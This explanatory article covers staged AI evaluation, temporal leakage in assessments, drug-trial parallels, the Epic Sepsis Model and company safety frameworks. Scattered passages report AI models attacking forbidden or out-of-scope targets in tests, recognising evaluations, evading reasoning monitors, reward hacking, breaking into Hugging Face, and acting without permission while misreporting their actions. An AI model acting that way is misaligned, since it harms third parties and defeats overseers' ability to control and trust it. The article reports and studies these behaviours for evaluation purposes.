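# Staged evaluation of AI systems before and after deployment

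## What is staged evaluation, and where does the idea come from?

Staged evaluation is the practice of testing an AI system at several points, from training to general use, and basing each assessment only on what people could know at the time. Each stage ends in a decision, such as whether to continue training the system or give outsiders access to it. The practice has precedents in drug trials, where researchers give a drug to more people as evidence about it accumulates, and in prediction research, where a forecast may use only data that existed when it was made.

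### One system from training to general use

GPT-6 Astra, a large language model that OpenAI released in September 2026, shows the sequence over a short period. On 7 August, while the model was still in development, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets risk thresholds and the safeguards each one requires, a model at the Critical level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The Business Times reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model, tightens controls* that OpenAI based its announcement on several days of preliminary evaluations and on outside experts' assessments. Before it had a firm finding, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements and moved development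 into isolated environments with restricted network access. At this point, OpenAI was deciding whether work on the model could continue, and under what conditions.

A second decision was about use inside OpenAI. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes "blocking" alignment evaluations, which the model had to pass before it could be used internally. These evaluations test whether the model stays within the bounds its developers intend. After the model passed, OpenAI restricted internal use for a period before making Astra more widely available inside the company as a coding agent.

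On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold but that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later, it gave a limited set of organisations access and announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that paying customers would follow "over the coming days". 9to5Mac's page *GPT-6* reports that Business and Pro customers got access a day after launch and Plus subscribers a few hours later. The first group therefore had the model to itself for about a day, and OpenAI had announced the wider release before that day began, so it is hard to see what the group's experience could have changed. OpenAI restricted advanced cybersecurity work more substantially, reserving it for a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to come later.

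The decisions recur once a model is in general use. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool-using traffic for unauthorised actions and can stop a task. On 22 September it also replaced Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. By 17 November it had published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for a successor to Astra.

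### Models, systems and two kinds of test

A model is the trained network that turns inputs into outputs. A system is the model together with everything around it: its instructions, the tools it can use, the filters on inputs and outputs, the monitors, and the rules on who may use it. This difference affects how to interpret test results. In a jailbreak test, attackers try to get a model to produce responses it would normally refuse to give. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, so the scores measure one layer of protection and leave out the classifiers that are also used in production.

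Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, define the system level more broadly, to include the people and organisations who act on the outputs. Above it they add a society level, where effects accumulate. For example, speech recognition makes more errors for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and a tester can measure this on the model alone. But whether those errors end up in court transcripts and skew judgments depends on how a court uses the software, so nobody can observe these effects until a court uses it.

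Tests also differ in what they measure. Capability evaluations measure the best a model can do when testers work hard to draw out its abilities, a process called elicitation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on that set too. Success on such a test shows that a model has the capability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since better prompts or tools might have produced a success.

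A behavioural evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed tempting but forbidden infrastructure next to them. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. (OpenAI's launch announcement gave Sol's figure as 48%, for what appears to be the same test.) The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a different simulation in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. Astra's zero in OpenAI's test therefore applies to one kind of situation, and a modest change in the situation gave a different result. Some of these results may also reflect evaluation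 awareness, the model's recognition that it is in a test. Astra often considered in its written reasoning that the institute's environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

### Stages, gates and information sets

A stage is a period in a system's life that has its own evidence and ends in a decision. A gate is that decision, together with the conditions that must hold before the system moves on. Deployment means any real use, including use inside the company that built the system. Release means giving access to people outside the company. By these definitions, OpenAI deployed Astra before releasing it. The distinction matters because a model that can break into well-protected systems can do damage from inside its developer's network.

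The information set at a gate is everything that the people making the decision could have known on that date. It includes results they could have read but didn't, such as a test result left unopened in a colleague's folder, but not results from the following month. It also depends on who is deciding, since a hospital that buys a system has not seen the developer's internal logs and the developer has not seen the hospital's wards.

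Number the gates in order of date and write I₁ for the information set at the first, I₂ at the second, and so on. As long as people keep their records, each set contains the one before:

I₁ ⊂ I₂ ⊂ I₃ ⊂ I₄ ⊂ I₅

For an AI developer, I₁ holds the design of the model, the training data, results on unfinished versions and whatever earlier models have taught. I₂ adds tests of a version that is ready for use by staff. I₃ adds the record of that internal use, tests of the whole system with its safeguards in place, and the findings of outside evaluators. I₄ adds what a restricted group of outsiders did with the system and what it did in their hands. I₅ adds general use up to the date of the latest decision. The assessment at gate k, call it Aₖ, may then depend on Iₖ and on nothing else:

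Aₖ = f(Iₖ)

If an assessor draws on something that entered only at a later gate, the fault is temporal leakage.

The information sets grow through outside events as well as tests of the system itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident became part of the information set for Astra's release, and OpenAI used it as the model for its test with the forbidden infrastructure.

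Older evidence stays in the set even if it is wrong or becomes less relevant. On 3 September the set held the wrong HealthBench values. The corrected values were added on 22 September, but anyone judging the release decision has to use the wrong ones, because those were in the set at the time. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. Its findings stay in every later set, though they become less relevant to the product as OpenAI changes what surrounds the model.

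### The precedent in medicine

Drug trials are the best-known example of staged evaluation. After laboratory and animal tests, a new drug passes through four phases in people. In phase I, investigators give the drug to some 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, to learn what dose people tolerate and how the body handles it. In phase II, they test it in up to several hundred patients, looking for a first sign that it works against the illness and for short-term side effects. In phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in roughly 300 to 3,000 patients to find out whether the benefit outweighs the harm. A regulator then decides whether to approve the drug. If the drug is approved, investigators use phase IV to look for rare or delayed harms and for effects in people whom the earlier trials left out. They run formal studies of several thousand patients and also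 draw on reports from doctors and patients, which can cover anyone taking the drug. These numbers are typical, but a trial in a rare disease may enrol far fewer people.

Phase IV comes after approval partly because earlier trials are too small to detect rare harms reliably. Suppose a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000. The chance that a trial of 3,000 people includes even one such case is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. Raising that chance to 95% would require about 30,000 people, ten times the size of a large phase III trial, and patients whom the drug would help would have to wait for the result. A million users after approval would include about a hundred cases on average.

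Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that drug trials can also miss side effects that arise from complex interactions at the point of use, and that doctors sometimes prescribe drugs for purposes nobody tested. They give the example of the COVID-19 vaccine. Reports to an American database of adverse events helped reveal myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and health authorities responded with a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for the group most affected, males aged 12 to 17. Evidence gathered after approval can also improve the tests done before it. For example, failures along racial lines in a database of medical-device incidents informed guidance on whom developers should include in their trials.

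Medical software already has a staged evaluation scheme. *Role of evaluation throughout the life cycle of biomedical and health AI* puts laboratory tests of a program's advice first, then studies in real clinics of whether doctors use the program and ever change a decision because of it, and only then formal trials of benefit to patients. This order is a matter of logic as much as caution, because a program that never changes what doctors do cannot benefit their patients, and a trial of it would be wasted. Formal trials are also harder to run for software than for a pill, because doctors generally know whether they have the software. Most studies therefore compare the time before its introduction with the time after, even though staff, treatments and costs change in between.

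The parallel with drugs is imperfect. A drug is the same molecule in phase IV as in phase I, but an AI model can be built into a new system after release. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix to its system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A drug also has a stated use, whereas Weidinger and colleagues stress that developers often design generative AI to be open-ended, which makes it hard to define what a trial should measure. Finally, a regulator decides whether a drug may be sold, while OpenAI itself set the thresholds for Astra and judged whether the model's safeguards met them.

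### The precedent in prediction research

The reason for gathering evidence in steps comes from medicine, and work on prediction adds a stricter rule about what evidence each step may use. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025), a preprint, applies this rule to AI governance. The rule comes from Hugo Roger Paz's models of why students drop out of engineering programmes at the National University of Tucumán in Argentina.

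Paz sorts his data into four levels: what exists before a student enrols (schooling, family background), what is recorded at enrolment (entry cohort, diagnostic tests), what accumulates during study (courses passed and failed), and outside conditions such as inflation and teachers' strikes. A prediction may use only variables that someone could have observed by the time it is made. Paz's early models broke this rule by using later course results to predict dropout at enrolment, and they looked very accurate. Once he enforced the rule, their accuracy fell, and the remaining variables were warning signs that a university could see in time to act on. He gives no figures for the drop, but some drop is to be expected, since failed courses are close to being the outcome itself.

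For AI, Paz proposes four observation windows following the same pattern. The design window covers what exists before deployment: choices of architecture, characteristics of the training data, the intended use, and documented capabilities and limits. The deployment window, meaning the point of release, covers the setting, the user population, links to existing systems and the first monitoring arrangements. The operation window covers actual patterns of use, performance measurements, incident reports, user feedback and signs of drift (gradual change in how the model performs). The ecosystem window covers market structure, competition, regulation in other countries and new technology. Each assessment may use only the information available in its own window. Paz finds this restriction missing from existing rules, including the EU's AI Act.

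Paz acknowledges that nobody has implemented his scheme, that its empirical basis is a single university, and that he developed both the student models and the argument for transferring them. He therefore asks for independent evaluation. The scheme's first three windows follow one another in time, but the fourth can overlap with any of them. A competitor's launch or a new law can arrive during training, just as inflation can rise during a student's first term.

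### Five stages

Paz's design window is also too coarse for a system like Astra, because OpenAI had to decide on further training and on internal use before any outsider had access. Dividing a system's life by the decisions made about it gives five stages. News from the wider world can arrive at any stage, so it has no row of its own.

| Stage | Question | Evidence available at the gate | Decision |
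|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training | What is the model becoming able to do, and is it safe to go on? | I₁: design, training data, tests of unfinished versions, experience with earlier models | Continue, pause, or tighten security |
| 2. Before internal use | Can the developer's own staff and agents use it safely? | I₂: adds capability and behaviour tests of a usable version in isolation | Open to internal use, restrict that use, or hold back |
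| 3. Before release | Can outsiders have access, and with which safeguards? | I₃: adds the record of internal use, tests of the whole system, outside evaluators' findings | Release, delay or withhold |
| 4. Limited release | Does the system behave among real users as the tests suggested? | I₄: adds logs and reports from a restricted group | Widen access, hold it steady, narrow it or withdraw |
| 5. General use | Which harms appear only with scale, time or unforeseen uses? | I₅: adds monitoring, incident reports and outside research to date | Keep, correct, restrict or withdraw, again and again |

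## What information may each stage use?

An assessment may use only inputs that were available by the date of the decision. People often break this rule without noticing, because data are usually dated by when something happened, but the rule depends on when someone could have known about it.

Suppose a company decides on 1 March whether to release a new chatbot. On 25 February an outside researcher finds a prompt that defeats the filters on the company's current chatbot, which the new one will share, and on 4 March she tells the company. The discovery came before the decision, but the company could not have used it. Write e(x) for the date of the event that an input x describes, and a(x) for the date from which the decision makers could have used x. For a decision on date D:

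x is admissible if and only if a(x) ≤ D

Nobody can observe an event before it happens, so e(x) ≤ a(x). Excluding everything that happened after D is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because it would not exclude the researcher's discovery.

Most inputs are also made from other inputs. A failure rate, for example, depends on a set of transcripts, the instructions for grading them and the software that did the counting. It becomes available only when the last of these does:

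a(x) = the latest a(z) among all the ingredients z of x

### One release decision, input by input

The table applies the rule to the 1 March decision. Red-team results come from testers who attack a system. A grading prompt is the set of instructions for a language model that reads transcripts and marks failures.

| Input | Date of the events | Available from | Admissible on 1 March? |
|---|---|---|---|
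| Red-team results for the new chatbot | February | 20 February | Yes |
| Usage logs of its predecessor | January | End of January | Yes |
| The researcher's prompt | 25 February | 4 March | No |
| Complaint rate for the new chatbot | First half of March | 15 March | No |
| February transcripts, graded with a prompt rewritten on 10 March | February | 10 March | No |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the original prompt marked 12 of 1,000 red-team transcripts as failures. After release, staff rewrite the prompt to catch the problems in early user complaints, and run it on the same transcripts. It now marks 31. Nobody had that figure on 1 March, because the complaints shaped the new prompt. Treating it as a February result because all the transcripts date from February would make the red-team exercise look better at anticipating trouble than it was. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026),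 a paper on software for detecting leakage in biomedical studies, describes the general mistake of processing old inputs using information from later observations. The new prompt may well be better, and the company can use it at the next gate, provided it dates the result 10 March.

The January logs are admissible even though they come from real use, because the rule excludes only what people learned after the decision. An earlier system that is still in service keeps producing admissible evidence until the day of the decision. Its logs are often the only record of what real users do, and OpenAI, for one, has forecast a new model's behaviour from earlier traffic. If the new chatbot attracts different users or fails in different ways, the logs will be a poor basis for a forecast, but using them still won't be leakage.

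### Point-in-time correctness

Benchmarks for prediction methods have to enforce the same rule, and a recent audit found that a popular one did not. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (Wang, Qu et al., 2026) examines four datasets from the Temporal Graph Benchmark. Each is a list of dated interactions, such as a user playing a song or one country exporting crops to another. The task is to predict how a user's or country's future interactions will be distributed, for instance how a user will divide listening time among genres. As the test moves forward in time, the benchmark gives the method the correct answers to earlier questions, and the method is allowed to learn from them.

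Wang and colleagues call an evaluation point-in-time correct if two conditions hold for every question:

- every interaction that the method has received dates from strictly before the moment of the question;
- every earlier answer that it has received was already complete by that moment, meaning that the period which the answer summarises had ended.

The conditions treat the boundary differently. The method must not use an interaction stamped at the exact moment of the question, because that interaction may be part of the answer. It can use an answer whose period closes at that moment, because such an answer contains nothing from afterwards. Release decisions raise the same problem when records carry only a date, because a test result dated 1 March may have arrived before or after that day's meeting. Recording the hour or closing the file the evening before solves this.

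None of the four datasets met both conditions. In three of them, each answer summarised a single day about five days after its date stamp, although the documentation said it covered the following week. The benchmark released each answer as soon as it had scored the question, so on the dataset of Reddit posts, a method predicting day 15 on day 10 could already have the answers for days 10 to 14. In the fourth dataset, on agricultural trade, every transaction in a year had the same date stamp as the question about that year, and the benchmark processed all of them before requesting the prediction. A simple counter that added up the trade just processed scored a perfect 1.000 without predicting anything. When Wang and colleagues withheld the current year's trade, the counter scored 0.855.

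They then corrected the timing and ran the methods again. On the three daily datasets, methods that learn from earlier answers lost between 3% and 17% of their score, which measures how well they rank the ten most likely items. On the trade data, methods that add up recent interactions lost about 14%. Scores for methods whose inputs had not leaked hardly changed, so the order of the leaderboard changed too. On a dataset of cryptocurrency transactions, the best published method, NAVIS, fell from joint first to seventh of eight when it ran in the mode that uses earlier answers. Its other mode, which uses only interactions, was better on all three daily datasets, so anyone who had picked a configuration from the leaderboard would have picked the wrong one.

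The change in ranking is arguably more serious than the loss of a few per cent. Leakage raises the score of whichever method has access to the leaked information. If it inflated every score equally, a reader could still choose the best method. A developer comparing two ways of red-teaming a model would have the same problem if staff had revised only one of them after reading complaints. The benchmark's data files had not changed since 2023, so the problem affects every published result that relied on them and on the official testing procedure.

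### The provenance check

Wang and colleagues found the fault by reconstructing what each answer covered. Making the software refuse late information from the start takes less work. Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, propose a protocol called LEAP that does this for models predicting which students will fail an online course. They tested it on 32,593 enrolments at the Open University, with a prediction at the end of each of the first eight weeks.

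The protocol sets a cutoff, such as day 7, and deletes every later record from each source table before the program combines tables or computes totals. If the program instead added up a student's clicks over the whole course and then filtered by date, the total would still count clicks from after the cutoff, because a total doesn't include the date of each click.

The program then runs a provenance check. For each student and each group of inputs, it records the latest timestamp among all the records it accessed. If any of these timestamps is later than the cutoff, the program halts without producing a result, so nobody can overlook a warning and report the score anyway.

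To measure how much difference this makes, Lê and colleagues deliberately let later records back in. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen student who passed above a randomly chosen one who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. At day 7, the best model had an AUC of 0.715 under the protocol and 0.967 with the leaks. Leaking only later submissions and grades raised it to 0.962, nearly all of the gain. Without leaks, the best AUC after eight weeks was 0.860, still lower than the leaky model's AUC at day 7.

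The check is only as reliable as the timestamps it uses. The Open University data record when a student submitted an assignment, e(x), but not when the grade came back, a(x). Lê and colleagues state the assumption that each grade is visible from the day of submission. If an essay was submitted on day 6 and graded on day 20, the check would therefore allow its grade to be used at day 7.

A company could run the same check on the evidence for a release. If the company logged the grading prompt as an input with its own date, the regraded transcripts from the example would have a latest timestamp of 10 March, and the program would stop. If it logged only the transcripts, the latest timestamp would be in February and the result would pass.

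### The Epic Sepsis Model

If evaluators choose the wrong decision date, a model can look far more useful than it is, even when it receives no information from the future. The best-documented case concerns sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so a program that recognises sepsis before doctors do would be valuable. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, built the Epic Sepsis Model to do this, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Every 20 minutes, the model uses a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100.

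Outside researchers found the sepsis model much weaker than earlier reports had suggested. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a review, gives the results of a validation by Wong and colleagues, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The model had an AUC of 0.63. Its alerts caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the alerts were correct. The model was therefore a poor early-warning system, but these figures don't measure how much of its accuracy came from the doctors' own work. Its inputs include orders for antibiotics, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis.

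*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2024) examined that question using 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. No record shows when a doctor first suspects sepsis, so the researchers used a stand-in, the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis). In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers then scored the same model on the same patients three times, changing only the point after which they ignored its predictions. They counted a stay as flagged if the score reached 6, the hospital's alert threshold.

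| Predictions counted | AUC | Flagged stays that involved sepsis | Sepsis stays that the model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the first order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The middle row closely matches the 2021 result. In the bottom row, the model does slightly worse than chance. About 5% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis, the same share as among all patients, so an alert at that point gave a doctor practically no information.

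Every score in the table used only records that existed when the model computed it, so a check of timestamps would have found no fault. But the model was supposed to help doctors decide when to start treatment, so D is the moment of that decision, and an antibiotic order arrives too late to count. Evaluating the model up to discharge implicitly moves D to the end of the stay. Even the sepsis criteria are a late marker. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the onset time given by a standard definition of sepsis.

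Copying doctors does not explain all of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because predictions made earlier in a stay also have less data to use. The typical sepsis patient's record held 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its score also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's larger fall is consistent with the suspicion that it relies on doctors' decisions, but both models ended up near chance, so it is hard to say how much of the drop is due to each cause.

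The study also covers a single medical centre. An Epic spokesperson responded in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, that organisations using the model in different workflows had published on its benefits for patients. In a comparison of nine hospitals, described in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, though with many false alarms. These AUCs are hard to interpret without knowing which predictions they count, because the first version's AUC on one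 set of patients ranged from 0.87 to 0.47 depending on that choice.

Written notes raise the same difficulty. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, tried to predict from notes whether patients would go home the day after spine surgery. They warn that filtering notes by date isn't enough, because a note from the day of the operation may already mention the plan to send the patient home. They call this leakage. The rule as stated here admits the note, because it existed at the time. But a prediction based on it only repeats a decision already made, so it is of little use to a hospital. An evaluator has to check that each input was available by date D and that D comes before the decision the prediction is meant to inform.

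### Language models that may already know the outcome

Language models add a route for leakage that no timestamp on the inputs can reveal. In a survey of language-model forecasting, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish feature leakage, in which the material given to the forecaster contains later information, from parametric leakage, in which the model learned the outcome during training. ("Parametric" refers to the parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.)

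Suppose that in September the company from the example wants to know whether a language model could have predicted the March complaints. It gives the model the release file exactly as it stood on 1 March and asks for a forecast. Every document in the file passes the provenance check. But if the model's training data run to June and include news reports about the complaints, its answer may come from those reports instead of the file. A correct answer then doesn't show that anyone could have reached it in March. The model's written reasoning can't show where the answer came from, since a model can produce a sensible argument for an answer that was in its training data.

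The company could use a model whose training data end before 1 March, but it would then be testing an older model and would have to switch off web search or restrict it to pages as they stood on that date. It could also ask about future events, whose outcomes no training data can contain. Xu and colleagues recommend live tests of this kind. These tests are the cleanest solution, but the company has to wait for the outcomes, which may take years for a question about a rare harm.

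Parametric leakage can also enter through a grader. If the company keeps its February grading prompt but runs it on a language model trained in the summer, the model's training data may include reports of the chatbot's failures, making it more likely to flag them. Because the grading model affects the result, the log should include its training cutoff next to the date of the prompt.

### Do existing rules leak?

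Paz, whose observation windows appear in the previous section, argues that the main frameworks for governing AI suffer from temporal leakage because they mix assessment before deployment with outcomes after it. He criticizes the European Union's AI Act, the AI Risk Management Framework of the American standards agency NIST, and the recommendation on AI of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

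Paz criticises the AI Act for sorting systems into risk categories by intended use and field of application, which assumes that what people can see before deployment predicts the harm that follows. He thinks the gravest harms often come from developments that nobody can observe beforehand: users change their habits, the system interacts with other systems, its outputs end up in new training data, and the people it affects adjust their behaviour. He grants that the NIST framework acknowledges uncertainty, but objects that it has no systematic method for telling which risks an assessor can observe at which point. Without one, assessors who use deployment information in pre-deployment decisions will be overconfident, as Paz was when his early student models used later course results.

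The trouble with this argument is that a system's intended use is known before release. The judgement that some fields are riskier than others does draw on outcomes, but they are the outcomes of earlier systems. Paz says so later in the same paper, where he objects that the frameworks deem fields high-risk because past deployments there caused harm. If a regulator treats a new hiring program as high-risk because older ones discriminated against women, that evidence was available before the decision, just like the predecessor's logs from January, so using it is not leakage under the rule a(x) ≤ D.

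Paz's two complaints also describe opposite problems. Leakage gives an assessor too much information and makes predictions look better than they are, whereas a category that misses harms arising only in use is based on too little. Paz offers no case in which the AI Act's categories looked suspiciously accurate, and he names no provision that puts a system's later outcomes into its own earlier assessment.

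His case is stronger on forecasting, because classification by intended use may still forecast badly. Past harm in hiring may have come from employers' own practices, which the software merely automated. If so, the record of older programs is weak evidence about a new program in a different firm. A general-purpose chatbot may also be used to screen job applicants even though its developer never intended that. He is also right that a framework should specify what information each assessment may use, because otherwise an outsider can't check for leakage. A regulator that moves a system into a stricter category after new harms appear is making a new decision with more information. Leakage would occur if someone added those harms to the original assessment without changing its date.

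## What can be learned before release, and what cannot?

Before release, a company can learn about a new model only from tests, its staff's use of the model, and what earlier models have done. Testing begins on unfinished versions, and outsiders often run their tests in the last days before release.

### Tests during training

During training, a developer saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, which testers can run much like a finished model. Checkpoints from reinforcement learning (RL) need the closest monitoring. In this phase, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. The model may write code and use tools, so it can already do damage. It may also learn reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

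OpenAI has used small training runs to decide about a large one. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it explained that its largest planned RL run would stay on hold while it trained and tested models at smaller scale. Small runs cost less and carry less risk, but this approach assumes that the large run will produce similar behaviour.

In September OpenAI proposed guidelines for RL training, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines, which don't cover deployment, would have developers set thresholds that block a run and track whether models recognise tests. Developers would also use checkpoints to attack the sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models run, and close any gaps they find. OpenAI wants to build towards a safety case for training, a structured argument, backed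 by evidence, that the work is safe enough to go ahead, but it calls this an aspiration.

OpenAI has also proposed tying such gates to a model's general ability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would rely on several evaluations, including perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

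Some outsiders now have access at this stage. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which ITPro lists in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo is sending six people for four months.

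### Tests before internal use

The next tests use a version that staff could work with, to find out how it will behave with access it has not yet had. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model used by OpenAI staff can reach more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI therefore relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring at this stage.

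Apollo's assignment shows how much of the evidence is still missing at this point. It will assess four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted subversion during internal use;
- monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

A company can examine training and run tests before it opens a model to staff, but it can check the third claim only afterwards. The fourth claim affects how far the others can be trusted, because a clean record is weaker evidence that a model never tried to misbehave if the model can hide its reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

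### Tests before release

Before release, the developer tests a near-final model and the safeguards around it. OpenAI ran two sets of tests on GPT-6.2 to see whether it could speed up AI research. In the "initial stage" tests, the model had to find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed and write faster code for one of the company's chips. In the "secondary stage" tests, it trained or improved AI models itself. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. It was the first model OpenAI had released at that level.

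Government institutes and independent evaluators test the model at about the same time. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra's alignment and how well monitors could follow its reasoning. Independent groups usually get little time for testing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed on five business days with Astra and received four, after narrowing what it would assess. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a pre-release test.

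Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames this on evaluators' weak bargaining power, since they depend on the companies for access. That dependence can also make evaluators less independent after a test ends. METR has disclosed that receiving free computing power and access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, although it takes no other compensation from them.

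### From a test result to a gate

A company framework turns a test result into a decision by setting a capability threshold, the safeguards required at that threshold, and who decides whether those safeguards are good enough. OpenAI and Anthropic define these differently.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each area of risk. A model at High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at Critical could open new ones. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk, and it requires such safeguards for a Critical model during development as well. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the safeguards. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

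Triggering a safeguard may require weaker evidence than announcing that a model has crossed a threshold. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and on that basis alone it began monitoring every use of the model with tools. If the company had waited for certainty, it would have developed a possibly Critical model under weaker controls.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online analysis of the framework's current version, noted that the company had not yet specified safeguards for Critical capabilities. It also found that the internal controls triggered by High capabilities varied by area. In cybersecurity, High capabilities probably required safeguards against misalignment during large-scale internal use, while in biology the listed requirements were security controls and, for outside users, protection against misuse. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety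 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework now that models were reaching its thresholds.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A model would cross one of its four thresholds, on automated research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic would also consider it crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled, which the company defines as two years' progress in one, and automation was a plausible cause. If the usual yearly gain is equivalent to 9 times as much computing power, the gain in a year at double the pace would be equivalent to 9 × 9 = 81 times as much.

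Anthropic does not specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering models in use, their safeguards and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another oversight body at the company, must approve it too.

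Anthropic can use a model internally before publishing an analysis of its risks. Once it determines that the model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish. Its commitment to delay development applies if it has a model over the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic dropped its earlier, broader commitment to pause but did not lower its existing protections. Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one developer pauses alone, less careful developers may set the pace.

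OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after pre-release tests found safety problems. It announced the decision on 28 September 2026, having planned to launch the model in October. In tests, the model had sometimes continued without asking for permission and had not always reported accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI faced a trade-off between making the model persist with hard tasks and keeping it within its authority.

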